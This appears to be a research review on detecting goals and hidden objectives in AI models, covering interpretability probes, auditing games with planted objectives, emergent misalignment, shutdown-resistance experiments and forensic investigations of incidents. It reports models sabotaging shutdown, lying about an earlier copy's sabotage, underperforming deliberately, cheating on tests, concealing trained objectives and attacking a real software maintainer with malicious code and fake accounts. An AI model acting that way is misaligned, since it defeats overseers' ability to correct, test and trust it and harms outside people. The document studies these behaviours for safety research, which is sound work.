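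The patching experiments give another reason to doubt that the model uses the map. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was best on both. They used only pairs that the model handled correctly. They then copied activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, trying three layers and four places: the whole text of the grid, only the cells that differed, the tokens just before the reasoning, and the tokens just after it. The model's move did not change in any of the 456 attempts.

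Patching all the layers at once did change the move, but only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. This is weak evidence about whether the model has an internal map, because replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is close to giving the model the other grid, and replacing them just before the answer is close to giving it the other answer.

The single-layer failures don't show that the model has no map either. Arghal and colleagues think the information is spread over many layers, so changing one layer leaves the rest intact. Patches made after the reasoning may also fail simply because the model has usually chosen a move in its chain of thought by then. Still, researchers changed a network's plan in Sokoban and the network followed the new one, while Arghal and colleagues have no comparable result for GPT-OSS-20B's map.

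### Plans before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from the same kind of activations. It predicted all ten at once so that it could not use earlier moves to guess later ones. Using activations from after the reasoning, the best decoder got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activations from before the reasoning. For sequences of five moves or more, decoding was more accurate from the activations before the reasoning, with the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%.

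The map changed similarly, with the probe's accuracy falling from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from a broad picture of the grid and a longer plan towards the next move. This makes sense because the model has to output one move, and once it has chosen "left", it no longer needs to represent where the goal is.

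Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, far less than 7.3%, but a decoder that had only the rough direction of the goal would also do much better than chance, because routes across a grid often repeat the same move. The model reasons afresh before every move, so it may not have chosen the fifth move when it makes the first. Arghal and colleagues note that larger decoders did not consistently do better, which suggests that the decoder was not solving the grid itself. However, the decoders had only 3,000 routes to train on, and a large decoder can do worse by overfitting. Grids with two equally short routes would be a better test, because a decoder that predicted which one the model would take would be using more than the direction of the goal.

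### A classifier for goal-directedness

The studies described so far look for a particular goal, map or plan. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead try to detect from a system's internals whether it is goal-directed at all. They start from three ways of generating a policy. The first picks actions at random. The second gives every situation a random reward and finds a policy that earns high reward. The third does the same but rewards only a few situations, so doing well usually requires looking further ahead.

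They then train a classifier to tell policies from two of these sources apart. If it sees equal numbers of each during training, and gives a new policy π a probability p of coming from the more goal-directed source, the score is

G(π) = p / (1 − p)

A policy with p = 0.8 scores 4, meaning the more goal-directed source is four times as likely as the other to produce it. In small artificial environments with ten situations, the classifier could separate reward-seeking policies from random ones. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same situation forever, which random policies do more often. But the classifier could not reliably separate policies with few rewards from those with many.

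For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced rewards with training losses. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on maths problems. One version learned from every token of the solutions, and another from one randomly chosen token per solution. They then trained a classifier on the two models' activations and tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. As they had predicted, it ranked the one-token model as the most goal-directed, followed by a ten-token model and then the all-token model.

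The classifier detected a real difference, but probably not in goal-directedness. A randomly chosen token gives on average the same training signal as all the tokens together, but with much more noise. Both models therefore learn to continue the same solutions, and neither has to look further ahead than the other. The classifier may instead have detected how much each model had learned. When Xu and Rivera describe their code, they mention the last tokens rather than random ones. If the code did use the last tokens, the losses would differ, but predicting the end of a written solution still isn't working towards a distant reward.

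Xu and Rivera are cautious about their own method. In a game where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, they took policies that had learned to play well and changed 70 to 80 of the actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They call their tests in this game inconclusive.

### One goal, many mechanisms

Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach of searching for goals inside networks, and use Xu and Rivera's work as their example of it. Their first objection is that two systems, or one system on different occasions, can pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms. A probe trained to recognise one mechanism may miss the others.

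Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese in the maze network, but they missed other parts that also track it. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* compares versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that were trained differently in grid environments. It finds two fundamentally different algorithms, one of which relies on a map-like representation of space. A probe for maps could therefore miss a model that navigates with the other algorithm.

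The more mechanisms vary in practice, the more serious the problem is. The Sokoban networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar mechanisms, and Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network of another design. Researchers who know a model's design and training may therefore have a fair idea of what to look for, but they have less to guide them when the model's goal arose by accident.

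*Trying to isolate objectives*, an informal early attempt, shows how the search can fail. It trained a network on one reward and then on another. If the resulting change in the weights corresponded to the change in the network's objective, subtracting it from the original network should have made that network avoid the second reward. It did not, even after further training to restore its abilities. The post suggests that the second round of training changed how the network acts as well as what it aims for. It also raises the possibility that a small network has no separate objective to isolate, only many habits that different situations trigger.

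Rajcic and Søgaard's second objection is that a goal depends partly on the environment. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A complete study of its brain might find a yellow detector and nothing about cheese. Similarly, an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same planet.

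The mouse example shows that internal evidence alone may not reveal what a system is after, but it can suggest useful experiments. A researcher who finds the yellow detector can put a yellow sponge and some white cheese in the maze. If the mouse goes for the sponge, "it is searching for cheese" was true only in places where the yellow things were cheese. Someone who had watched the mouse only in its usual maze would have had no reason to predict that it would go for the sponge.

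They also argue that a system may have no representation of its goal at all. They cite a 2024 study in which Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found that cells in mouse brains tracked progress through a task rather than the goal itself. But researchers can also look for progress towards a goal. Arghal and colleagues tried to decode the distance to the goal square from GPT-OSS-20B, and their best probe was off by 2.7 steps on average. If researchers know that some state tracks progress, they can move possible goals around and see which one the state follows.

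### Reading a network's task from its weights

To support their view, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the groups lay in different places. They then used a linear and a non-linear classifier to predict each network's task from its raw weights. Both classifiers ended up at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks.

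The conclusion is much too strong, because a network's weights determine everything it does. Anyone could identify the task by running the network on points from both tasks and seeing which it sorts correctly. If it sorted both sets equally well, a classifier would have no difference to find. The experiment shows that two particular classifiers could not identify the task from a list of weights.

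Standard classifiers might fail on raw weights because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) explains that swapping the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Even a layer of ten units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. A standard classifier treats the fifth number in one list as comparable to the fifth number in another, although they may belong to units with unrelated roles. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) therefore warns that feeding raw weights to a standard classifier causes serious problems.

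One way to avoid the problem is to give every network the same inputs and compare the outputs, which are in the same order for every network. Another is to use a classifier that ignores the order of the hidden units. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) argues that training leaves structure in the weights that encodes a network's properties, although such symmetries make it difficult to read. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their result may reflect the type of classifier, but they discount this because the linear and non-linear versions both failed. Ordinary classifiers of either kind have the same difficulty with reordered units, so the second failure does little to rule out that explanation.

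The experiment also differs greatly from the research it is used to criticise. Xu and Rivera, Bush and colleagues, and Arghal and colleagues all read a network's activations or memory while it processes known inputs, rather than its raw weights. And a network that sorts points into two groups does not pursue a goal, so failing to identify its task is weak evidence about whether researchers can find an agent's goal. A better test would be to train many agents to seek different things in the same mazes, fit a probe to the activations of some, and check whether it could identify what the others were seeking.

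## Models trained to have a hidden aim

Researchers can test a method for finding goals by training a model to have a known goal. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have an objective and keeps it secret from the other teams, who investigate the model and try to identify it. If they fail, their methods missed something, whereas finding nothing in an ordinary model could also mean that there was nothing to find.

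### A model that exploits its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to please reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, even where the reward models' preferences are faulty. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training:

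1. The model learned from invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, which supposedly favour answers that recommend a film, for instance, or give a country's population in brackets.
2. The researchers trained it on answers that exploited the biases, then used reinforcement learning to reinforce this behaviour.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective under questioning.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. It is unclear how much interpretability contributed, because Marks and colleagues had trained their sparse autoencoder on data that included the planted documents, and Google DeepMind's point about text search applies to this game too.

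Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a ready-made autoencoder that had never processed the documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers, they found one that responded whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film, adding needless decimal places or encouraging the user to vote. The feature also responded to the planted documents. This suggests that the habits share some internal mechanisms. But in the original Llama the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, so its usual meaning would have been little help to an investigator.

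It is less clear that the model was pursuing high scores. One piece of evidence for this is that the model began to exploit five biases that the researchers had left out of the second stage, although it had only read about them. A version that learned by copying high-scoring answers generalised less well. On the other hand, one of the 52 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that blame a model's behaviour on flaws in its training. A model pursuing high scores should have kept quiet about its training from the start. Before the third stage, it readily explained its habits when questioned, and in one published answer it even mentioned the penalty for doing so. The researchers had to train it to keep quiet, so its later silence is not evidence that it was pursuing high scores.

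Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play Marks and colleagues' game repeatedly. A single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the objective. In one case, an agent used the tools to identify a possible tendency to recommend bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, since the researchers had also used this game to develop them.

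How hard it is to detect a hidden aim depends heavily on how well the model hides it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag two harmless ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators could not reliably distinguish models altered to conceal their abilities from harmless ones.

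### Questioning a model and looking inside it

A single hidden objective cannot show which methods work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

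The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. The table gives the success rate for some of the tools, averaged over all 56 models:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
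| Having it write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of its answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts of conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only what the model writes. The five tools that use the model's activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. They made little difference when the model had learned from conversations, and they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points after the stronger concealment training.

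A tool can provide good evidence without helping the investigator. Without the helper model, the three best tools were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

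These results depend partly on the investigator. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and a person who saw the programming features might have thought of the tests. But the investigator would still have had to go a step beyond the list of features. Chalmers's objection to lists of active concepts applies here, and also to a case where the agent succeeded. One model argued against AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. Those features indicated the topic, and the agent learned the model's attitude to it by asking about particular laws.

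The agent could also find a topic without internal tools. To expose the model that praised Anthropic's staff, the agent had it write the user's side of a conversation. The users it invented said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour, while none of the internal tools helped.

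AuditBench rewards an investigator for naming a behaviour, and a model could show most of the 14 behaviours without having an aim. "It always flatters the user" counts as a correct answer whether the model is trying to win the user over or has only learned to open with a compliment. To distinguish these, the investigator could tell the model that the user dislikes compliments and see whether it finds another way to please them.

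### The misaligned persona

Training sometimes changes a model more broadly than anyone intended. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

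To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most. They then amplified these one at a time in the original GPT-4o, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original model give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. The feature could also serve as a warning, because it was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the test questions did not yet reveal any misalignment.

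This gives a plausible function-level explanation of why training on bad car advice also causes bad behaviour on other subjects. GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Training on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character because that makes such advice more probable, and the character's other behaviour becomes more probable too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) adds that the same training weakens a feature associated with the usual assistant. Amplifying that feature brought the rate of misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models.

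It is harder to say whether the feature explains an agent or only a style of writing. Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction, and amplifying the toxic persona produces answers like those of a comically evil character. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, also found evidence for style. They studied one model that gave malicious answers and another that agreed with users' beliefs when it should not have, and found that one feature had the strongest effect on both problems. That feature responds to heated political argument, and amplifying it makes a model write aggressive, over-the-top text. An extreme tone could lead a model both to threaten people and to tell them they are right, but it is hard to think of one aim that would do so.

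Style does not explain everything, though. Some reasoning models that had learned to give bad answers wrote in their chain of thought that they were playing a "bad boy" or some other character. Wang and colleagues interpret the toxic persona as a simulated character with consistent traits. Such a character affects what the model advises as well as how it words the advice. In Dennett's terms, someone who knows that the model is playing a villain can predict its answers on subjects the bad training never covered.

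Even so, a villain's traits do not amount to a goal. Researchers can use them to predict that the model will recommend crimes, but not which outcome it would work towards if it had several ways of getting there. In the main test, researchers graded answers to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so the model never had to overcome an obstacle. Researchers could give it a task with real tools, make the harmful option take several steps, and block the first one. A model with only a nasty style would make nasty remarks but still do the task. If the model instead looked for another way to do harm, and stopped looking when researchers suppressed the persona feature, the feature would help explain an aim.

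Wang and colleagues also found behavior closer to this kind in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. It gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona was more active in it. This is a correlation, and learning to cheat may have changed much else in the model.

The misalignment was also easy to remove. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its malicious answers. This fits a switch between characters better than a deeply rooted aim, although other harmful tendencies may be harder to reverse. Wang and colleagues say their case was fairly simple to investigate because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like and had a version of the model from before it appeared.

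### Whether planted aims are too easy to find

The way researchers plant a hidden aim may be part of the reason investigators can find it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on the same 10,000 random web texts, computed the difference between the two models' activations, and averaged it across the texts at each of the first five tokens.

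The difference revealed the subject of the narrow training, even though the web text was unrelated to it. The researchers translated the difference into words, and added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, and its difference translated into "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When they asked the model trained on false baking facts for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, adding the difference made it write about cake.

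An agent based on GPT-5 that had these readings and could ask each model five questions identified the general nature of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the readings but with 50 questions did so for 39%. The details were harder to identify, and even with the readings the agent earned at least four points out of five for only 30% of the models.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its errors by favouring cake-related predictions on every input. To test this, they took the part of the activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the original model's values. The models became worse at predicting the documents they had trained on, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the training also weakened the traces, even at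 one ordinary text for every ten narrow ones, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

A purchasing model trained only on documents praising one supplier would probably reveal the supplier's name in this way. If it had instead come to favour the supplier while training on thousands of different tasks, there might be no such trace. Minder and colleagues also compared narrowly trained models with versions from before their chat training. The traces of narrow training still stood out, which suggests that they are far stronger than those of ordinary training.

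One result in AuditBench fits this explanation. Models trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary, were harder to investigate than models trained on documents. But the two groups also differed in other ways, so the ordinary conversations may not be the reason. AuditBench's internal tools examined only the altered model and did not compare it with the original, which may be why they did so much worse than the readings of Minder and colleagues.

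The same caution applies to a more recent result. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested models with planted objectives, such as promoting a brand of mousse cake. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, and the texts that most strongly activated it named the cakes. However, the ranking compared text in which the model pursued the objective with text in which it did not, and an investigator who could sort the text that way would already have a good idea of the objective.

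Planted aims could be harder to discover by questioning than aims that arise in ordinary training, even if they are easier to read from activations, because researchers usually train the model to deny a planted aim and ordinary training may not. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* proposes creating test models through a process that could plausibly occur in a real model, such as learning to cheat during reinforcement learning, so that their internal representations are more likely to match the real ones. When Anthropic studied behaviour that nobody had planted, investigating agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of experiments on the model no better than agents that only read the transcript.

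## Investigating why a model misbehaved

When researchers train an aim into a model, they can check an investigator's answer against it. They have no such check when a model does something alarming that nobody planted. Anthropic once caught Claude Opus 4.5 inventing web search results in place of defamatory claims about the company, which looked like deception. A closer look suggested that the model had mistaken the claims for an attempt to manipulate it, and that training had taught it to ignore such attempts. A model that wanted to protect Anthropic might have written the same thing, but its developers would have needed to respond quite differently.

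### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, a safety organisation, gave models a series of simple maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly instructed not to. The rates varied greatly between models and depended on how clear the instruction was. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

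The obvious worry is that these models want to survive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the experiment to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted. It counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so a model that first saved its answers or read the shutdown script failed. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs:

| Situation | Complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown beforehand | 7% |
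| Told that a shutdown message may appear and that it must comply | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Told the same, and that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

When the model failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the maths or at least avoid losing its work. The team concluded that the model was unsure which of two instructions mattered more. The last row is the best evidence for this, because completing the task would remove the model's reason to resist if it only wanted to finish, but not if it wanted to survive. The rows with clearer instructions are weaker evidence, because a model with a mild wish to survive might still obey a firm order.

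Other safety researchers replied that this does not remove the concern, because the model worked out that being switched off would stop it from doing its task and acted to prevent that. This is instrumental reasoning, which means pursuing something because it helps achieve a further goal. Staying switched on is useful for almost any task, so a model can resist shutdown even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. An explicit order may outweigh this reasoning in one case, but developers cannot list every harmful action that might help with some task.

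Defenders of the DeepMind result accept that the model reasoned this way, but think it matters where the goal came from. If a model takes its goal from the prompt, developers can also put limits in the prompt and say that the limits take priority. A model with a goal of its own might ignore them. Critics answer that a model could work out afresh in each session that staying switched on helps it achieve whatever goal it has been given, so it could be dangerous without a lasting goal.

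The DeepMind and Palisade teams both think that the resistance to shutdown came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and Palisade's researchers say they never claimed that it came from a wish to survive. The teams differ over the remedy, because Palisade found that telling models that shutdown takes priority did not stop every model from resisting. Palisade's researchers also note that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a given behaviour, so one successful wording reveals little about motive. This objection is weaker for the runs where shutdown came after the task, because there the DeepMind team used the original instructions and changed only what the model would lose by being shut down.

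Both explanations in this dispute are agent-level. The two teams could compare them without looking at activations because the two motives would lead to different behaviour once the task is over.

### Model forensics

In 2026, researchers began to develop a method called model forensics for investigating why a model misbehaved. Its central question is whether the model knowingly went against what its users or developers wanted, or caused harm without realising it. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper from that year, sets out two steps. Investigators first read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about the motive. They then change the prompt or the environment so that the hypotheses predict different behaviour, and add other methods where these help. Because they never learn the true motive, they look for several independent experiments that support the same conclusion.

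The chain of thought only has to suggest good hypotheses, so the method can tolerate some unfaithful reasoning. Aditya and Gerson applied it to several open models, including DeepSeek R1. In one example, R1 took a maths test and found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself. According to the note, the copy had secretly made the questions easy to prevent anyone from assessing the model for use in autonomous weapons. When the researchers asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs.

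R1's reasoning often included remarks such as "We are the same model", which suggested that it lied to be consistent with its earlier self. It might instead have lied because it objected to weapons, so the researchers changed the author of the note to a whistleblowing employee with the same concern. The rate of lying fell to 7.4%, a much larger drop than in other models. R1 doubted the note about equally often in both versions, so greater trust in its own word does not explain the difference.

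They also intervened on the reasoning itself by having R1 write a different sentence whenever it wrote one about the earlier copy's identity. The rate of lying fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so these sentences helped cause the lying, but most of it continued without them. The chain of thought pointed to the right factor but did not contain the whole process by which that factor led to lying.

### The funding email

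Aditya and Gerson's most detailed case concerns Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model. They asked it to improve an email seeking investment in a company based in Myanmar. In a legal review among the company's documents, the model found that the main client was a government agency using the product to track an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs. In other runs, it refused to continue or only polished the pitch. When the researchers replaced the review with a harmless one, the model never added a warning.

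The model's reasoning mentioned human rights, the law, the investors' interests and the fact that nobody was supervising the work. The researchers removed or reversed these considerations one at a time. To remove the ethical problem, for instance, they had the product track vehicles instead of people. They also had the model justify each edit it made to the email, and counted how often it gave each reason when it disclosed the surveillance:

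| Reason | Gave this reason | Disclosure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | 100% | 54% |
| Complying with the law | 97% | 56% |
| Ethical concerns | 84% | 35% |

The model gave ethical concerns least often of the three, but removing them made the most difference. Ranking the reasons by how often the model gave them would have produced the wrong order, partly because a reason can appear in every justification and still have little effect. When the researchers made the model rank its motives, it usually put human rights first, which agrees with the experiments. Its reports were more useful when it had to choose between reasons than when it could list them all.

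Even without the ethical content, the model still disclosed the client's work in about a third of runs. The rate came close to zero only when the researchers removed several factors together, some of which seemed unimportant until others were gone. In one set of runs with several factors already removed, the disclosure rate was 18%. Moving the company to Sweden lowered it only to 13%, and removing a passage about how the company misdescribed its client to investors did not lower it at all, but making both changes lowered it to 3%. Apparently either factor alone could keep the model disclosing the work, so an investigator who removed them one at a time would have dismissed both.

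The recipient affected whether the model disclosed the surveillance as much as the content did. The model disclosed it in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a possible buyer of the company, but in 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model mainly wanted to protect recipients who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. A model that wanted to expose the abuse should have told the reporter and the regulator more often. As a further check, they asked the model about 70 runs in which it had warned investors, and each time it chose protecting the recipient over holding the company to account.

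But the recipients differ in more than whether they could lose money. An email to a landlord has a different purpose from a pitch to investors, and few people would mention a client's human rights record to a landlord. The legal review was also marked internal, so the model might have thought the board had a right to see it and the reporter did not. Confidentiality cannot explain why the model told investors so often, but it could explain part of the gap between the board and the reporter. Researchers could separate the effect of confidentiality from that of financial risk by having the model write to someone who has a right to see the document but no money at stake, such as an internal ethics officer.

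The main result has a similar weakness. Tracking an ethnic minority is an ethical problem, but it also exposes investors to scandal and the company to legal trouble. Replacing people with vehicles probably removed some of those risks too, so the fall from 65% to 35% may overstate how much ethics alone contributed. With vehicles, the model gave ethical reasons in 26% of its justifications, down from 84%, and relied more on investor and legal reasons. This suggests that the change worked roughly as intended, but it doesn't show that the other motives stayed the same.

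Counterfactual tests can also fail because the model does not interpret a change as the researchers expect. In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, R1 read that developers would not deploy it and would make it unlearn its skills if it scored above 50% in arithmetic. It deliberately failed 60.5% of the time, which could look like self-preservation, but its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted it to fail. When the researchers added a sentence saying that they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability, it still failed deliberately in 34.9% of runs. In its reasoning, R1 often acknowledged the new sentence but decided that the warning about deployment mattered more. Someone who looked only at the failure rate might have concluded that confusion was not the main cause. The rate fell to 4.2% when the researchers rewrote the documents to make it clearer that the warning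 was not an instruction.

Investigators therefore need the chain of thought a second time, to check whether a change altered what the model took to be true. The two steps are less independent than they appear, because a chain of thought that misrepresents how the model interprets its situation can mislead investigators about both which hypothesis to test and whether the test worked.

### Claude Mythos 5 in a cyber test

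In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for general release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

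During the attack, the model wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character. If it really believed this, it was seriously mistaken about its surroundings. In August, the institute told reporters it did not yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used counterfactual tests to investigate this. On long tasks, a model regularly replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it about the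 maintainer.

After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

If a false belief had been the only cause of the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model. Two explanations remain: the model may have recognized that the maintainer was real and carried on regardless, or it may have drawn that conclusion only when asked, while still treating the maintainer as simulated during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make the model behave well may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. Aditya and Gerson saw a similar inconsistency in Kimi K2 Thinking, which often cheated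 in a guessing game by opening the file that contained the answer. When asked about its own cheating, it called this legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did so when asked about the same conduct in the third person.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching conclusions because they allowed it to continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability does not explain the errors. All the invalid arguments also supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

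The researchers believe that the model's motive was probably to complete the task, but say that this is difficult to analyse. In their experiments, "simulated" was always the convenient answer, so a model that habitually assumes everything in a test is fake would make the same errors without any motive. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could design a task that the model can complete only if some person is real. Motivated reasoning should then produce bad arguments that the person is real, while the habit would still produce bad arguments that the person is simulated.

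Motivated reasoning is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model expressed no concern about harm that it would have needed to argue away.

The same team also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios to see how common such attacks are. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. Low rates can have different explanations. GPT-5.5 never tried, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, so it might attack if those were smaller. Opus 5.5 never tried either, mainly reasoning that an attack would be harmful or outside the limits of the task. But newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment,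 and the researchers cannot say how much of the improvement comes from that.

### What internal evidence added

Järviniemi and colleagues relied on the models' behaviour, reasoning and answers. They acknowledge that the reasoning and answers come from the models under investigation and are hard to verify. Anthropic also had access to the activations, and it had used them in an earlier report, published in September 2026, on four separate incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests. One of these also involved Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.

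In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Much of the evidence that changed Anthropic's view was behavioural. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when researchers showed them individual results from the incident without the preceding history, so the signs were clear enough for the model to understand. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. It stopped attacking only when they gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

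The activations added little by comparison. They "weakly suggested" that the model's statements sometimes did not match its internal state, or were more confident than that state. This agrees with the other evidence but would not have established much by itself.

That is disappointing, because internal evidence should be well suited to answering a question these incidents raise. When Mythos 5 ignored the fact that the maintainer was real, investigators needed to know whether the model represented him as real during the attack. This question is about the model's beliefs rather than its goals, but a probe to answer it would still be hard to train, because investigators can no longer safely use the model's own statements to label the examples.

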